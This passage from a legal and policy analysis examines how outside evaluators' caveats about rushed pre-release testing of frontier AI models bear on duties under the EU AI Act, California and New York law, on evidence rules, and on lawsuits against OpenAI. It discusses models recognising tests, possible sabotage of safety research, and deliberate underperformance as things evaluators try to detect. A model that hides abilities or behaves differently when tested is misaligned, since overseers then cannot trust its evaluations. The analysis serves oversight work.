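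Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under these provisions. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum. A finding that the company misled the public could still hurt it more than the California penalty.

### New York, Illinois and California's audit laws

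The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois together as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A caveat should serve a similar, though not identical, purpose in all three states.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The version the legislature first passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A caveat could have been relevant under that version, because a release is harder to call reasonable if testing left dangerous abilities unexamined. The amended Act follows SB 53's model of published frameworks and disclosure. A lawyer who relies on an article about the earlier version could plead a duty that no longer exists.

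The amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so a developer can't violate it by releasing a model in 2026. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If evaluators complain about the same undisclosed limit in release after release, the state may be able to show more than one violation and seek the higher penalty.

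Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, so the auditor could also use the caveat. If the audit covers whether the developer followed its own framework, the auditor can compare each promise about outside testing with what the evaluators reported. The auditor should then ask about any published complaint about a one-week window, and an audit report that ignored it would deserve less trust. But such an audit would not establish that the developer's procedures bring out a model's full ability, because a developer could pass with a framework that promises very little elicitation.

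An annual audit can also come months after a release. The auditor can then establish whether the developer kept its promises, but it is too late to give the evaluator the extra weeks it needed for testing before the release.

California adopted further laws in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office calls them the nation's first standards for independent third-party audits and assessments of AI. How much they help in interpreting caveats will depend on whether the standards require assessors to report limits on their own work, as financial auditors must. If they do, a missing caveat would be informative, and an assessor who did not disclose a short evaluation window could be at fault even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

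### Where a caveat bears on each duty

In the table, "testing" means that a caveat can help prove that a developer failed to test or assess a model properly. "Disclosure" means that it can help prove only that the developer omitted or misdescribed something. The British entry is for comparison.

| Duty | What a caveat bears on | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(a): evaluate the model to the state of the art | Testing | The evaluation lacked a technique or budget that competent testers used, if the provider's own tests had the same gap |
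| AI Act, Article 55(1)(b): assess and mitigate systemic risk | Testing | The provider relied on a test that could not support its conclusion |
| Code of Practice: state-of-the-art elicitation (signatories) | Testing | The scaffold, token budget or other method was too weak |
| Code of Practice: external evaluators with adequate time and access (signatories) | Testing | The evaluator had much less than 20 business days, or lacked access that the test needed |
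| Code of Practice: Model Report (signatories) | Disclosure | The provider left out or misdescribed the limits of an outside test |
| AI Act, Article 91: answer requests for information | Disclosure | The provider's answer about evaluators was incomplete or misleading |
| AI Act, Article 92: give the Commission access to the model | Neither | Nothing, because a private evaluator's access is a separate matter |
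| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) and (d): incident reports and cybersecurity | Neither | Nothing about these duties |
| SB 53: follow the published framework | Testing, if the framework promises a particular kind of test; otherwise neither | The developer did not provide the time, access or checkpoint it had promised |
| SB 53: describe third-party involvement and avoid misleading statements | Disclosure | The developer made an outside test sound more thorough than it was |
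| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027: framework and disclosure | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315: annual independent audit | Depends on what the audit covers | The auditor had a reason to question the developer's account of its testing |
| California's audit laws of September 2026 | Depends on what assessors must report | An assessor failed to disclose a limit on its own work |
| Voluntary testing by UK AISI | Neither | Nothing, because no statute obliges the developer to provide the model |

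## Moving from the evaluator's shortfall to the developer's

To use a caveat about an outside evaluator's test against the developer, a lawyer has to establish four facts:

1. The caveat is accurate.
2. The evaluator's result was too low.
3. The developer's own assessment had the same fault, or relied on the evaluator's result.
4. The missed ability matters to the duty.

A developer can defeat a claim of inadequate testing by disproving any one of the points it depends on. To establish that the developer misled people about the testing, the lawyer has to show only that the evaluator's caveat was accurate and that the developer's public account conflicted with it.

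### Proving each fact

Accuracy is usually the easiest to prove, because access logs and timesheets can confirm how much time the evaluator had and what it was allowed to do. To show that the result was too low, the lawyer needs signs that more effort would have raised it, such as a score that was still climbing when access ended.

Showing that the developer's own assessment fell short is harder, because the relevant records belong to the developer. A lawyer can connect the evaluator's caveat to that assessment in two ways. The first is to look for a fault that affected both evaluations. If the outside evaluator and the developer's staff both received the final checkpoint five days before launch, or both used a scaffold that cut off long instructions, whatever lowered the evaluator's score probably lowered the developer's too. The lawyer can learn from the caveat which fault to look for,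 but the proof has to come from the developer's run logs.

The other is reliance. The lawyer can check whether the developer's written argument that the model is safe still holds without the outside evaluator's result. If it doesn't, the limits of the outside test are also limits of the developer's argument. Otherwise, they hardly matter.

Evaluators rely on developers as well. If Anthropic had used a poor scaffold to obtain the benchmark scores it gave METR for Claude Mythos 5.1, the error would have carried over into METR's conclusion. When an evaluator agrees with a developer because it relied on the developer's results, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that each gathered their own.

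Whether the missed ability matters depends on how close the model was to the capability level the duty concerns. An extra 10 percentage points on a hacking test may put one model above a danger threshold but leave another far below it. However, a developer can breach a duty to use state-of-the-art methods even if the model turns out to be harmless.

### What developers can say in reply

Developers often answer that their own staff had longer and deeper access than any outsider. This is usually true, and it is relevant to whether the developer's assessment had the same shortfall. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several checkpoints during training, including versions without safeguards, and counted the highest score any of them achieved.

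However, access does not prove that a developer's staff used it well, and developers run out of time too. Anthropic did not run 3 of the 40 Cybench hacking challenges on Opus 4.6, citing "infrastructural and timing constraints". It also reports that its staff, under time pressure, used the model to debug the tests being run on it. A lawyer should therefore ask what the internal team did about the specific problem in the external evaluator's caveat. If the evaluator complained of a weak scaffold and the internal team used the same scaffold throughout, six months of access would not have fixed the problem.

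Another reply is that such caveats are routine. A routine caveat is weak evidence that a particular result was too low, but it may still be accurate, and a short testing period is still short when it is customary. Repeated complaints can also count against the developer, because it had a chance to plan for the problem. miclchen quotes Anthropic's description of the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". About four months later, UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6.

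The developer may also point out that the evaluator tested an earlier checkpoint, so its caveat is weak evidence about the released model. But the developer would then have trouble citing the same test as proof that the released model is safe, unless it had evidence connecting the two versions. Anthropic had such evidence for some of its own biology trials, which took too long to run on the final version of Opus 4.6. It compared the earlier checkpoint with the released one on automated tests and found their risk-relevant abilities comparable. Such a comparison supports applying the earlier result to the released model, but any flaw in the earlier test then also affects conclusions about that model.

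The developer's best reply is that other evidence supported its conclusion. METR accepted a version of this reply for Claude Mythos 5, when further evidence from Anthropic helped make up for the missing upper bound. Before accepting it, a regulator should check that the other evidence measured the same ability, did not have the same fault, and came before the release. Later evidence may show that the model was safe, but the developer could not have relied on it when deciding to release.

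### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

An evaluator can ask the developer about some of these matters before it finishes its report. According to *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" when it tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

Such a checklist is useful because outside evaluators cannot see some causes of a misleading score. An evaluator can improve its scaffold for weeks without learning that the developer has a much better one. It also cannot tell from the model's outputs alone whether something in training made the model's written reasoning a poor guide to what the model was doing. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.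 That conclusion is only as reliable as the reasoning METR could read, so the developer's information about that reasoning matters a great deal.

In a later dispute, accurate checklist answers would mostly help the developer, because they make it less likely that the evaluator's score was far too low. Inaccurate answers would help the other side more than a caveat expressing an outsider's suspicion, because they are the developer's own statements, made before release, about something it was in a position to know.

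However, the evaluator may have to take the developer's answers on trust, as METR did with OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An investigator with the power to demand documents could compare the answers with the company's internal test results. METR expected that extending the approach it used for GPT-5 to more capable models would take considerable work.

### A caveat as proof of a warning

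A caveat can also prove that the developer was told about a possible problem before it released the model, whether or not the evaluator was right. Suppose an evaluator writes to a developer on Monday that its scaffold crashes on long tasks and that the scores are probably too low. The developer releases the model on Friday without investigating the warning. Even if later tests show that the scores were correct, the developer took a known risk. This matters wherever a penalty depends on intent or negligence.

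For this purpose, the lawyer has to prove when the developer received the warning, who read it and how specific it was. Emails, shared chat channels and drafts are better evidence of the date than a published report, because the evaluator may have sent its concerns weeks before the report or only after the launch. The warning also has to be specific enough to act on. A developer who reads that "the agent ran out of tokens on 30 of the 50 longest tasks" knows what to rerun, whereas "our results are preliminary" doesn't identify a particular problem.

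The developer's response to the warning matters as much as the warning itself. It may have repeated the test with a better scaffold, delayed the release or decided that its own results already covered the gap. A developer that recorded a sensible reason for going ahead is in a much stronger position than one that never followed up on the warning.

Developers who publish evaluators' caveats in full make this kind of proof easier. A caveat in a system card on release day shows that the developer knew about it, but also makes it harder to claim that the developer concealed it. Regulators should avoid treating candour as the offence, or developers will have a reason to keep caveats out of their system cards.

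### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. Its system card describes short tests by several outside organisations and gives unusual detail about the company's own testing, so it is a good case for trying out the argument.

| Tester | Time | Subject | Result in the system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 3 working days, on an early checkpoint | Whether the model would sabotage AI safety research | No sabotage found; several limitations stated |
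| Apollo Research | Checkpoints on January 24 and 26; length of access not given | Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) | No formal assessment |
| CAISI | One week | Help with biology that matters to national security | None given |
| CAISI | One week | Hacking, alone and with experts | New vulnerabilities found in real software |

The first two tests concerned the model's behaviour rather than its ability. UK AISI warned that Opus 4.6 might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it, and said that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. It did not suggest that the model could do more than its scores showed.

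More time would have helped detect rare behaviour. If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a hypothetical 300 attempts without sabotage, the model might still sabotage up to one task in a hundred, and 600 such attempts would lower that limit to one in two hundred. But repetition would not help if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Opus 4.6 picked out a UK AISI simulation from a pair of conversations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

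Apollo stopped for the same reason. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. Only eight weekdays fell in the period from January 26 to the day before the release, and miclchen reports that Apollo indicated it had less time than those dates suggest. Apollo concluded that nobody should treat its work as evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

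A lawyer who cited Apollo's statement as a finding against the model would contradict Apollo. The statement does mean that Anthropic could not defend itself by citing Apollo's work as a sign of safety. Anthropic did not try to do this, and described the engagement as inconclusive.

Anthropic also knew about these limits before the release. Apollo co-wrote its summary for the system card, and the card's log of later changes does not list the summary or UK AISI's findings as additions, which is good evidence that Anthropic had both by then. This doesn't show that Anthropic ignored the limits. UK AISI later confirmed that its findings seemed representative of the final model. Anthropic ran its own automated audits, with about 2,400 conversations per model. It also used white-box access to repeat some of its tests while suppressing the model's internal signals that it was being tested.

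Yet Anthropic's work may have shared part of Apollo's problem. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer. METR, which saw an unredacted version, thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. This is much better evidence of a shared fault than Apollo's statement, because METR examined Anthropic's own assessment. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

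The CAISI tests did measure ability, but the system card contains no complaint from CAISI that a week was too short. The card says CAISI's analyses "used tens of millions of tokens" across hundreds of hacking challenges. If that was the total, the average challenge received well under 1 million tokens, far less than some hacking tasks require. The figure could also refer to single analyses, in which case the budgets may have been generous. An investigator would have to ask which is correct, but the answer would have limited importance because Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking ability and already reported that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of its own hacking tests.

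### How Anthropic tested the model itself

The clearest sign of under-elicitation in the Opus 4.6 card comes from Anthropic's own testing. In one test, the model had to make a piece of low-level software run faster. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. Someone who saw only the standard result would have concluded that the model could do about a day of expert work, but with the experimental scaffold it could do more than a week's. Anthropic wrote that the gap suggested "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling".

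Even so, the better scaffold did not change the outcome. Anthropic could use the test to rule out a dangerous ability only if the model stayed below a 100-fold speedup, and its average already exceeded that with the standard scaffold. On another set of research tasks, the model scored 0.6124, but Anthropic needed a score below 0.6. Most of the automated tests of AI research ability were no longer useful for showing what the model could not do, so a higher score on them would have added little.

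A time limit may also have affected one of Anthropic's biology trials. Experts planned how to reconstruct a difficult virus with a model's help, and Anthropic counted their critical errors. Those with Opus 4.6 had three days and made 6.6 errors on average. An earlier group with Opus 4.5 had four days and made 5.6. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the difference, so the newer model may have been more helpful than it looked. But the trial would have failed to rule out a dangerous level of help only if the average had fallen below 1.8. An extra day would have had to remove nearly three-quarters of the errors to bring it that low, so the shorter time limit probably didn't change the conclusion.

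Anthropic's threshold for AI research, called AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with better scaffolding and tools, could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

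The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its way of deciding "is breaking down" (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*). METR soon examined the survey in detail.

### When the evaluator criticises the developer's reasoning

The argument is much shorter when the reviewer examines the developer's own risk assessment, because nobody has to infer that the developer's work shares a fault found in a test carried out elsewhere. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe.

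Much of the criticism concerned the staff survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. Sixteen such answers can't establish that the chance is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

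METR also thought that parts of the survey could have pushed answers downwards. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table covered abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of those conversations. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the point from an updated review.

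METR's doubts about the employees' judgment need careful interpretation. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys about AI's usefulness. But the programmers overrated the AI, so the result does not suggest that Anthropic's staff underrated AI.

Another criticism was that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. Even if AI could not replace researchers completely, it might run all the experiments while people chose the direction, and progress could still speed up dramatically. A better survey about full replacement would not have addressed that risk.

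Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the problems as critical.

The finding is therefore useful against a developer only if the duty concerns the quality of the assessment. It would support a claim that Anthropic's written reasons were too weak for its conclusion, but it would undermine a claim that Anthropic had missed a dangerous ability, because METR thought the model did not have one. METR first sent its list of disagreements on March 25, seven weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so the list can prove that Anthropic knew about the survey's faults before it assessed later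 models, but not that it had METR's warning at the release.

METR's next review of this subject was about the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's August 2026 report treats a doubling of that pace, compared with the pace before AI began to accelerate it, as a warning sign. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic believed it had not reached that point but was less confident than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low. But METR thought it "plausible" that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is probably this doubling.

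METR chose "plausible" over the stronger "likely" because the estimates are uncertain and close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment, published on the same day as the review, that put the recent pace at about twice the earlier one, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) The threshold falls in the middle of that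 wide range, so the evidence can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review and wrote that it looked as if the company already had.

The dispute is over how to interpret a number close to a threshold, and none of this is evidence that a test was too short. METR had extensive internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The difference between Anthropic's public and private wording may be more useful to a lawyer than METR's opinion, because Anthropic wrote both versions.

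Reviewers who only read a document can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover an ability that nobody tested. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), for example, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their work "relatively lightweight".

### How far a caveat should change the estimate

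Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a caveat should affect the belief that an evaluator's result was too low. It is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often such a caveat appears when the result is too low, divided by how often it appears when the result is about right. Suppose that, before reading the caveat, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the result was materially too low. The odds are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. The numbers here are illustrative.

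| Caveat | Appears when the result is too low | Appears when it is about right | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: "our results are preliminary" | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Specific: "we left fixable failures unrepaired" | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |

The analyst converts odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, so 0.75 becomes 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43%. The routine caveat barely changes the estimate, while the specific one more than doubles it. Even then, the result is still more likely to be about right than too low.

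The starting figure matters as much as the caveat. With the same specific caveat, a 5% starting chance becomes about 14%, and a 50% chance becomes 75%. An analyst should therefore explain where the starting figure comes from, ideally from how often the results of similar tests later proved too low. The same formula applies to evidence in the other direction. If careful retests with more effort found no improvement, and that finding were a third as likely when the original result was too low as when it was not, the odds would fall from 0.75 back to 0.25.

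Even if there is a 43% chance that the evaluator's result was too low, the chance that the developer breached a duty to test properly may be lower. Suppose that, if the result was too low, there is a 50% chance that the developer's assessment shared the fault or relied on the result. If both are true, suppose there is a 40% chance that the missed ability matters to the duty. The chance that all three hold is 0.43 × 0.50 × 0.40, or about 9%. Internal logs that proved the shared fault would roughly double that figure, so they may help the case more than another caveat.

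An analyst can go most badly wrong by treating caveats with a shared cause as independent evidence. Suppose a developer delivers a checkpoint a week late. One evaluator writes that it had no time to repair its scaffold, and another writes that it had no time to rerun failed tasks. If each caveat has a ratio of 3, multiplying them gives 9, which would raise the 20% starting chance to 69% but count the same delay twice.

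That multiplication is valid only if one caveat doesn't make the other more likely once the analyst knows whether the result was too low. Here the late checkpoint caused both caveats, so after reading the first, the analyst should expect the second evaluator to complain whether or not the scores were too low. The second caveat's ratio is therefore close to 1, and the estimate should stay near 43%.

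If the second evaluator added something that the delay alone would not explain, such as a log showing scores still rising at the token limit, the analyst could give that fact its own ratio. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the estimate to 47%. If a system card, a newspaper and a list of testing windows all repeat one evaluator's caveat, the analyst should count it only once.

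## Putting the caveat before a regulator or court

An American regulator can open an investigation based on a caveat on an evaluator's website. To use the caveat at trial, the regulator's lawyers have to persuade a judge to admit it as evidence, and the judge may admit the same words from one document but not from another. EU law has few such rules, so the Commission and the EU's courts may consider almost any document and then decide how much weight to give it.

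### Which court hears the case

State attorneys general usually sue in their own states' courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight of them did so separately on October 14, 2026. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

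Cases brought by states tend to stay in state court. A defendant can often move a case to federal court if the two sides are citizens of different states, but a state doesn't count as a citizen of any state. A claim under federal law would also allow the move, so the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI expressly disclaims any federal claim. Private plaintiffs have more choice of court, and Florida's complaint cites a widow's suit against OpenAI in federal court.

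California's Evidence Code is the first source to check in a case about SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in federal court, and many states have modelled their own rules on them.

A party doesn't need admissible evidence to file a complaint. If the defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true. Admissibility matters later, when a party asks the judge to decide the case without a trial, and at trial. Agencies that hold their own hearings are often less strict about evidence. In formal hearings before California agencies, a document that a court would exclude can support other evidence, but it can't prove a point alone if the other side objects in time.

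### The rule against hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Section 1200 of California's Evidence Code excludes hearsay unless an exception applies, largely because the other side can't question whoever made the statement. METR's warning about o3 is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that METR had little time or that o3's scores were too low.

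METR's caveat is not hearsay if the lawyer only needs to prove that METR gave it, and the judge can admit it for that purpose alone. The caveat is therefore easiest to use in a case about misleading statements, or to show that the developer had been warned.

To prove that a caveat is true, a lawyer needs one of these routes:

| Route | California | Federal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposing party's own statement | Section 1220 | Rule 801(d)(2)(A) | Little |
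| A statement that the party adopted | Section 1221 | Rule 801(d)(2)(B) | Little |
| A statement by someone acting for the party | Section 1222 | Rule 801(d)(2)(C) and (D) | California requires authority to speak for the party; the federal rule also covers what employees say about their own work |
| Business records | Section 1271 | Rule 803(6) | The federal rule includes opinions; California's covers acts, conditions and events |
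| Official records | Section 1280 | Rule 803(8) | The federal rule includes the findings of official investigations in civil cases |
| Expert testimony | Sections 801 to 803 | Rules 702 and 703 | The tests for reliability differ |

Federal and California courts differ on when an employee's statement counts as the company's, and this could decide a case about rushed testing. If an OpenAI engineer told an outside evaluator that the company's own tests had been too short, a federal court could treat this as OpenAI's statement as long as testing was part of the engineer's job. A California court would also require evidence that OpenAI had authorised the engineer to speak for it on the subject.

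### One caveat in three documents

Suppose an evaluator writes: "We had six working days with the model. With more time for elicitation, its scores would probably have been higher." The six days are a fact that records can confirm, but the statement about the scores is the evaluator's opinion.

Both sentences are hearsay when they appear on the evaluator's own website, and no exception clearly fits. An independent evaluator does not speak for the developer. A lawyer might argue that the developer adopted the caveat by approving the text, as OpenAI had to do before METR could publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. But section 1221 applies only if the developer showed that it accepted the statement or believed it. Permission to publish may show only that the developer read the text and did not object to its release.

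The business records exception may cover the statement about the six days if a witness from the evaluator explains how its staff prepared the report and the judge finds their method trustworthy. In California, the exception probably won't cover the opinion. A federal judge could admit both sentences, but the developer would argue that a report written for the public is not a routine business record. API logs are better proof of the six days.

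The caveat becomes much easier to use once it appears in the developer's system card. If the developer writes that the evaluator had six working days, a court can admit that statement against the developer under section 1220. OpenAI would likewise have trouble objecting if a lawyer used its summary of METR's work on o3 to prove that the work lasted 15 days.

The evaluator's opinion needs more care, because a developer that quotes an opinion has not necessarily agreed with it. The developer has adopted the caveat if it adds "we therefore treat these scores as a lower bound", but not if it adds that its own tests used a better scaffold and found nothing more. If it quotes the opinion without comment, the judge has to decide from the context whether it agreed.

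Only the developer's opponent can use this route, so the developer can't use it to prove the favourable results in its own card. However, section 356 of the Evidence Code and federal Rule 106 stop lawyers from quoting misleadingly. If the opponent's lawyer reads out the passage about 15 days, OpenAI can ask the court to hear related parts of the summary, including its report that METR did not take the results as a sign of significant catastrophic risk.

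The caveat may qualify as an official record if it appears in a government institute's report. Section 1280 of California's Evidence Code covers records that public employees make as part of their duties, close to the time of the events, if the sources and method appear trustworthy. The Code counts foreign governments as public entities, so UK AISI staff could qualify as public employees. The rule again fits the statement about the six days better than the opinion.

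The federal rule is broader. It covers factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, and the US Supreme Court decided in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988) that these can include opinions and conclusions. But in *Toole v. McClintock* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the rule did not cover an agency's tentative findings. US AISI and UK AISI called their findings on o1 "preliminary in nature", so a developer could cite *Toole* to argue that the o1 report should be excluded.

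### When the evaluator has to testify

If no exception covers the opinion that the scores were too low, a witness has to testify to it. The person who ran the test can describe what happened, such as how many days the team had and which runs crashed, without qualifying as an expert. Only a witness who qualifies as an expert, whether that person or someone else, can estimate what the test missed.

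Judges screen expert testimony before admitting it. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California's Supreme Court confirmed that trial judges must exclude speculative expert testimony. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), California also requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted in its field. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not meets these requirements.

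An expert who testifies only that "more time would have helped" may fail these tests. An expert has a much better chance of passing them with a plot of the model's score against its token budget that shows the score was still rising when access ended. A developer might attack a time horizon as too new or too imprecise a measure, citing METR's own wide error bars.

A different expert would face the same hearsay problem. Under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), an expert in a California court may not present case-specific facts as true if they come only from inadmissible hearsay, and the state's appeal courts have applied this to civil cases too. The expert could explain that short testing windows often leave elicitation unfinished, because this is general knowledge in the field, but other evidence would have to prove that the evaluator had only six days with this model. Federal Rule of Evidence 703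 lets an expert rely on inadmissible material that others in the field would reasonably use, but normally prevents the side calling the expert from revealing it to a jury.

The developer's lawyer can then cross-examine whoever gives the opinion. If someone from METR testified about o3, these would be natural questions:

- How much higher would the scores have been, and how do you know?
- Which failures could you have fixed, and did you write them down at the time?
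- Did you ask OpenAI for more time?
- Have you published similar warnings about other models?
- Did you conclude that o3 was dangerous?
- Once the public could use o3, did you run the test again?

The last question may be the hardest to answer. An evaluator can often keep testing the public version after release. If it tried harder and the score barely changed, its caveat looks overcautious. If it never did, the lawyer can suggest it did not take its own warning seriously, although it may have moved on to the next model. The lawyer can also ask about the evaluator's ties to the developer.

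A witness may be less certain on the stand than in the original report. A California court can admit the earlier caveat as evidence that it is true if it contradicts the testimony and the witness has a chance to explain it (section 1235). In federal court, a party can usually use the caveat only to challenge the witness's credibility, unless the witness made the earlier statement under oath in a formal proceeding.

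### Suits that allege shortened testing

Several plaintiffs already accuse OpenAI of cutting its testing short, mainly for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had used ChatGPT heavily. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they argued in their original complaint that moving up the deadline "made proper safety testing impossible".

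In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to May 13, a day before a Google event. They claim that the company compressed months of planned evaluation into one week to meet that date, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for faults.

The Florida Attorney General made almost the same allegation in June 2026 under a state law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and listed offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" among the violations. The allegation also appears in two private suits from that month, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), a user named Allan Brooks blames an "intentional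 decision to curtail safety testing".

The repetition adds little proof, because the Raines attribute the one-week figure to unspecified "reports" and Florida supports its account with press articles. Both quote the same unnamed employee, who told the press that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A newspaper report of that remark is double hearsay, because the journalist is repeating what the employee said, and each statement needs its own exception. In California, a lawyer would also have to show that the employee had authority to speak for OpenAI. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher whom both complaints quote by name on rushed safety work, would be more useful because he could testify to what he saw.

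The Raines' best document is OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. They infer from it that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts, on which the model scored 100% in a category covering instructions for self-harm. When OpenAI later tested it in multi-turn conversations, it scored 73.5%. Because the card is OpenAI's own statement, the hearsay rule should not exclude it.

The drop is good evidence that the single-prompt test missed a weakness, but it doesn't prove that a longer testing period would have found it. OpenAI could have spent three months on single prompts and still scored 100%. The conversations in the later test may also have been harder in other ways. To win on this point, the Raines would need evidence that with more time OpenAI would have tested longer conversations and changed the product as a result.

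OpenAI can also answer the one-week claim. It says outside red teamers began testing in early March 2024, about two months before the launch. The claim may still be true of a particular set of evaluations. According to the Raines, OpenAI's preparedness team, which checks for catastrophic risks, described the process as "squeezed".

In the October suits, the states instead accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). An evaluator's caveat could help more with this claim than with one about the testing itself.

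The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", from which the models attacked Hugging Face. More testing of that kind would have increased the danger.

No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o for too short a time. The closest decision involves another company, Character.AI, and does not concern testing time. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The Raines and Florida also do not cite an external evaluator's caveat in their claims about testing, so even a ruling for them might not settle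 how a court would treat such a caveat.

### Confidentiality agreements and subpoenas

Much of the best evidence about an evaluation is in emails, drafts and logs covered by a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). An NDA can stop an evaluator from volunteering this material to a journalist or private plaintiff, but it does not excuse the evaluator from obeying a valid subpoena (a legal order to produce documents or testify).

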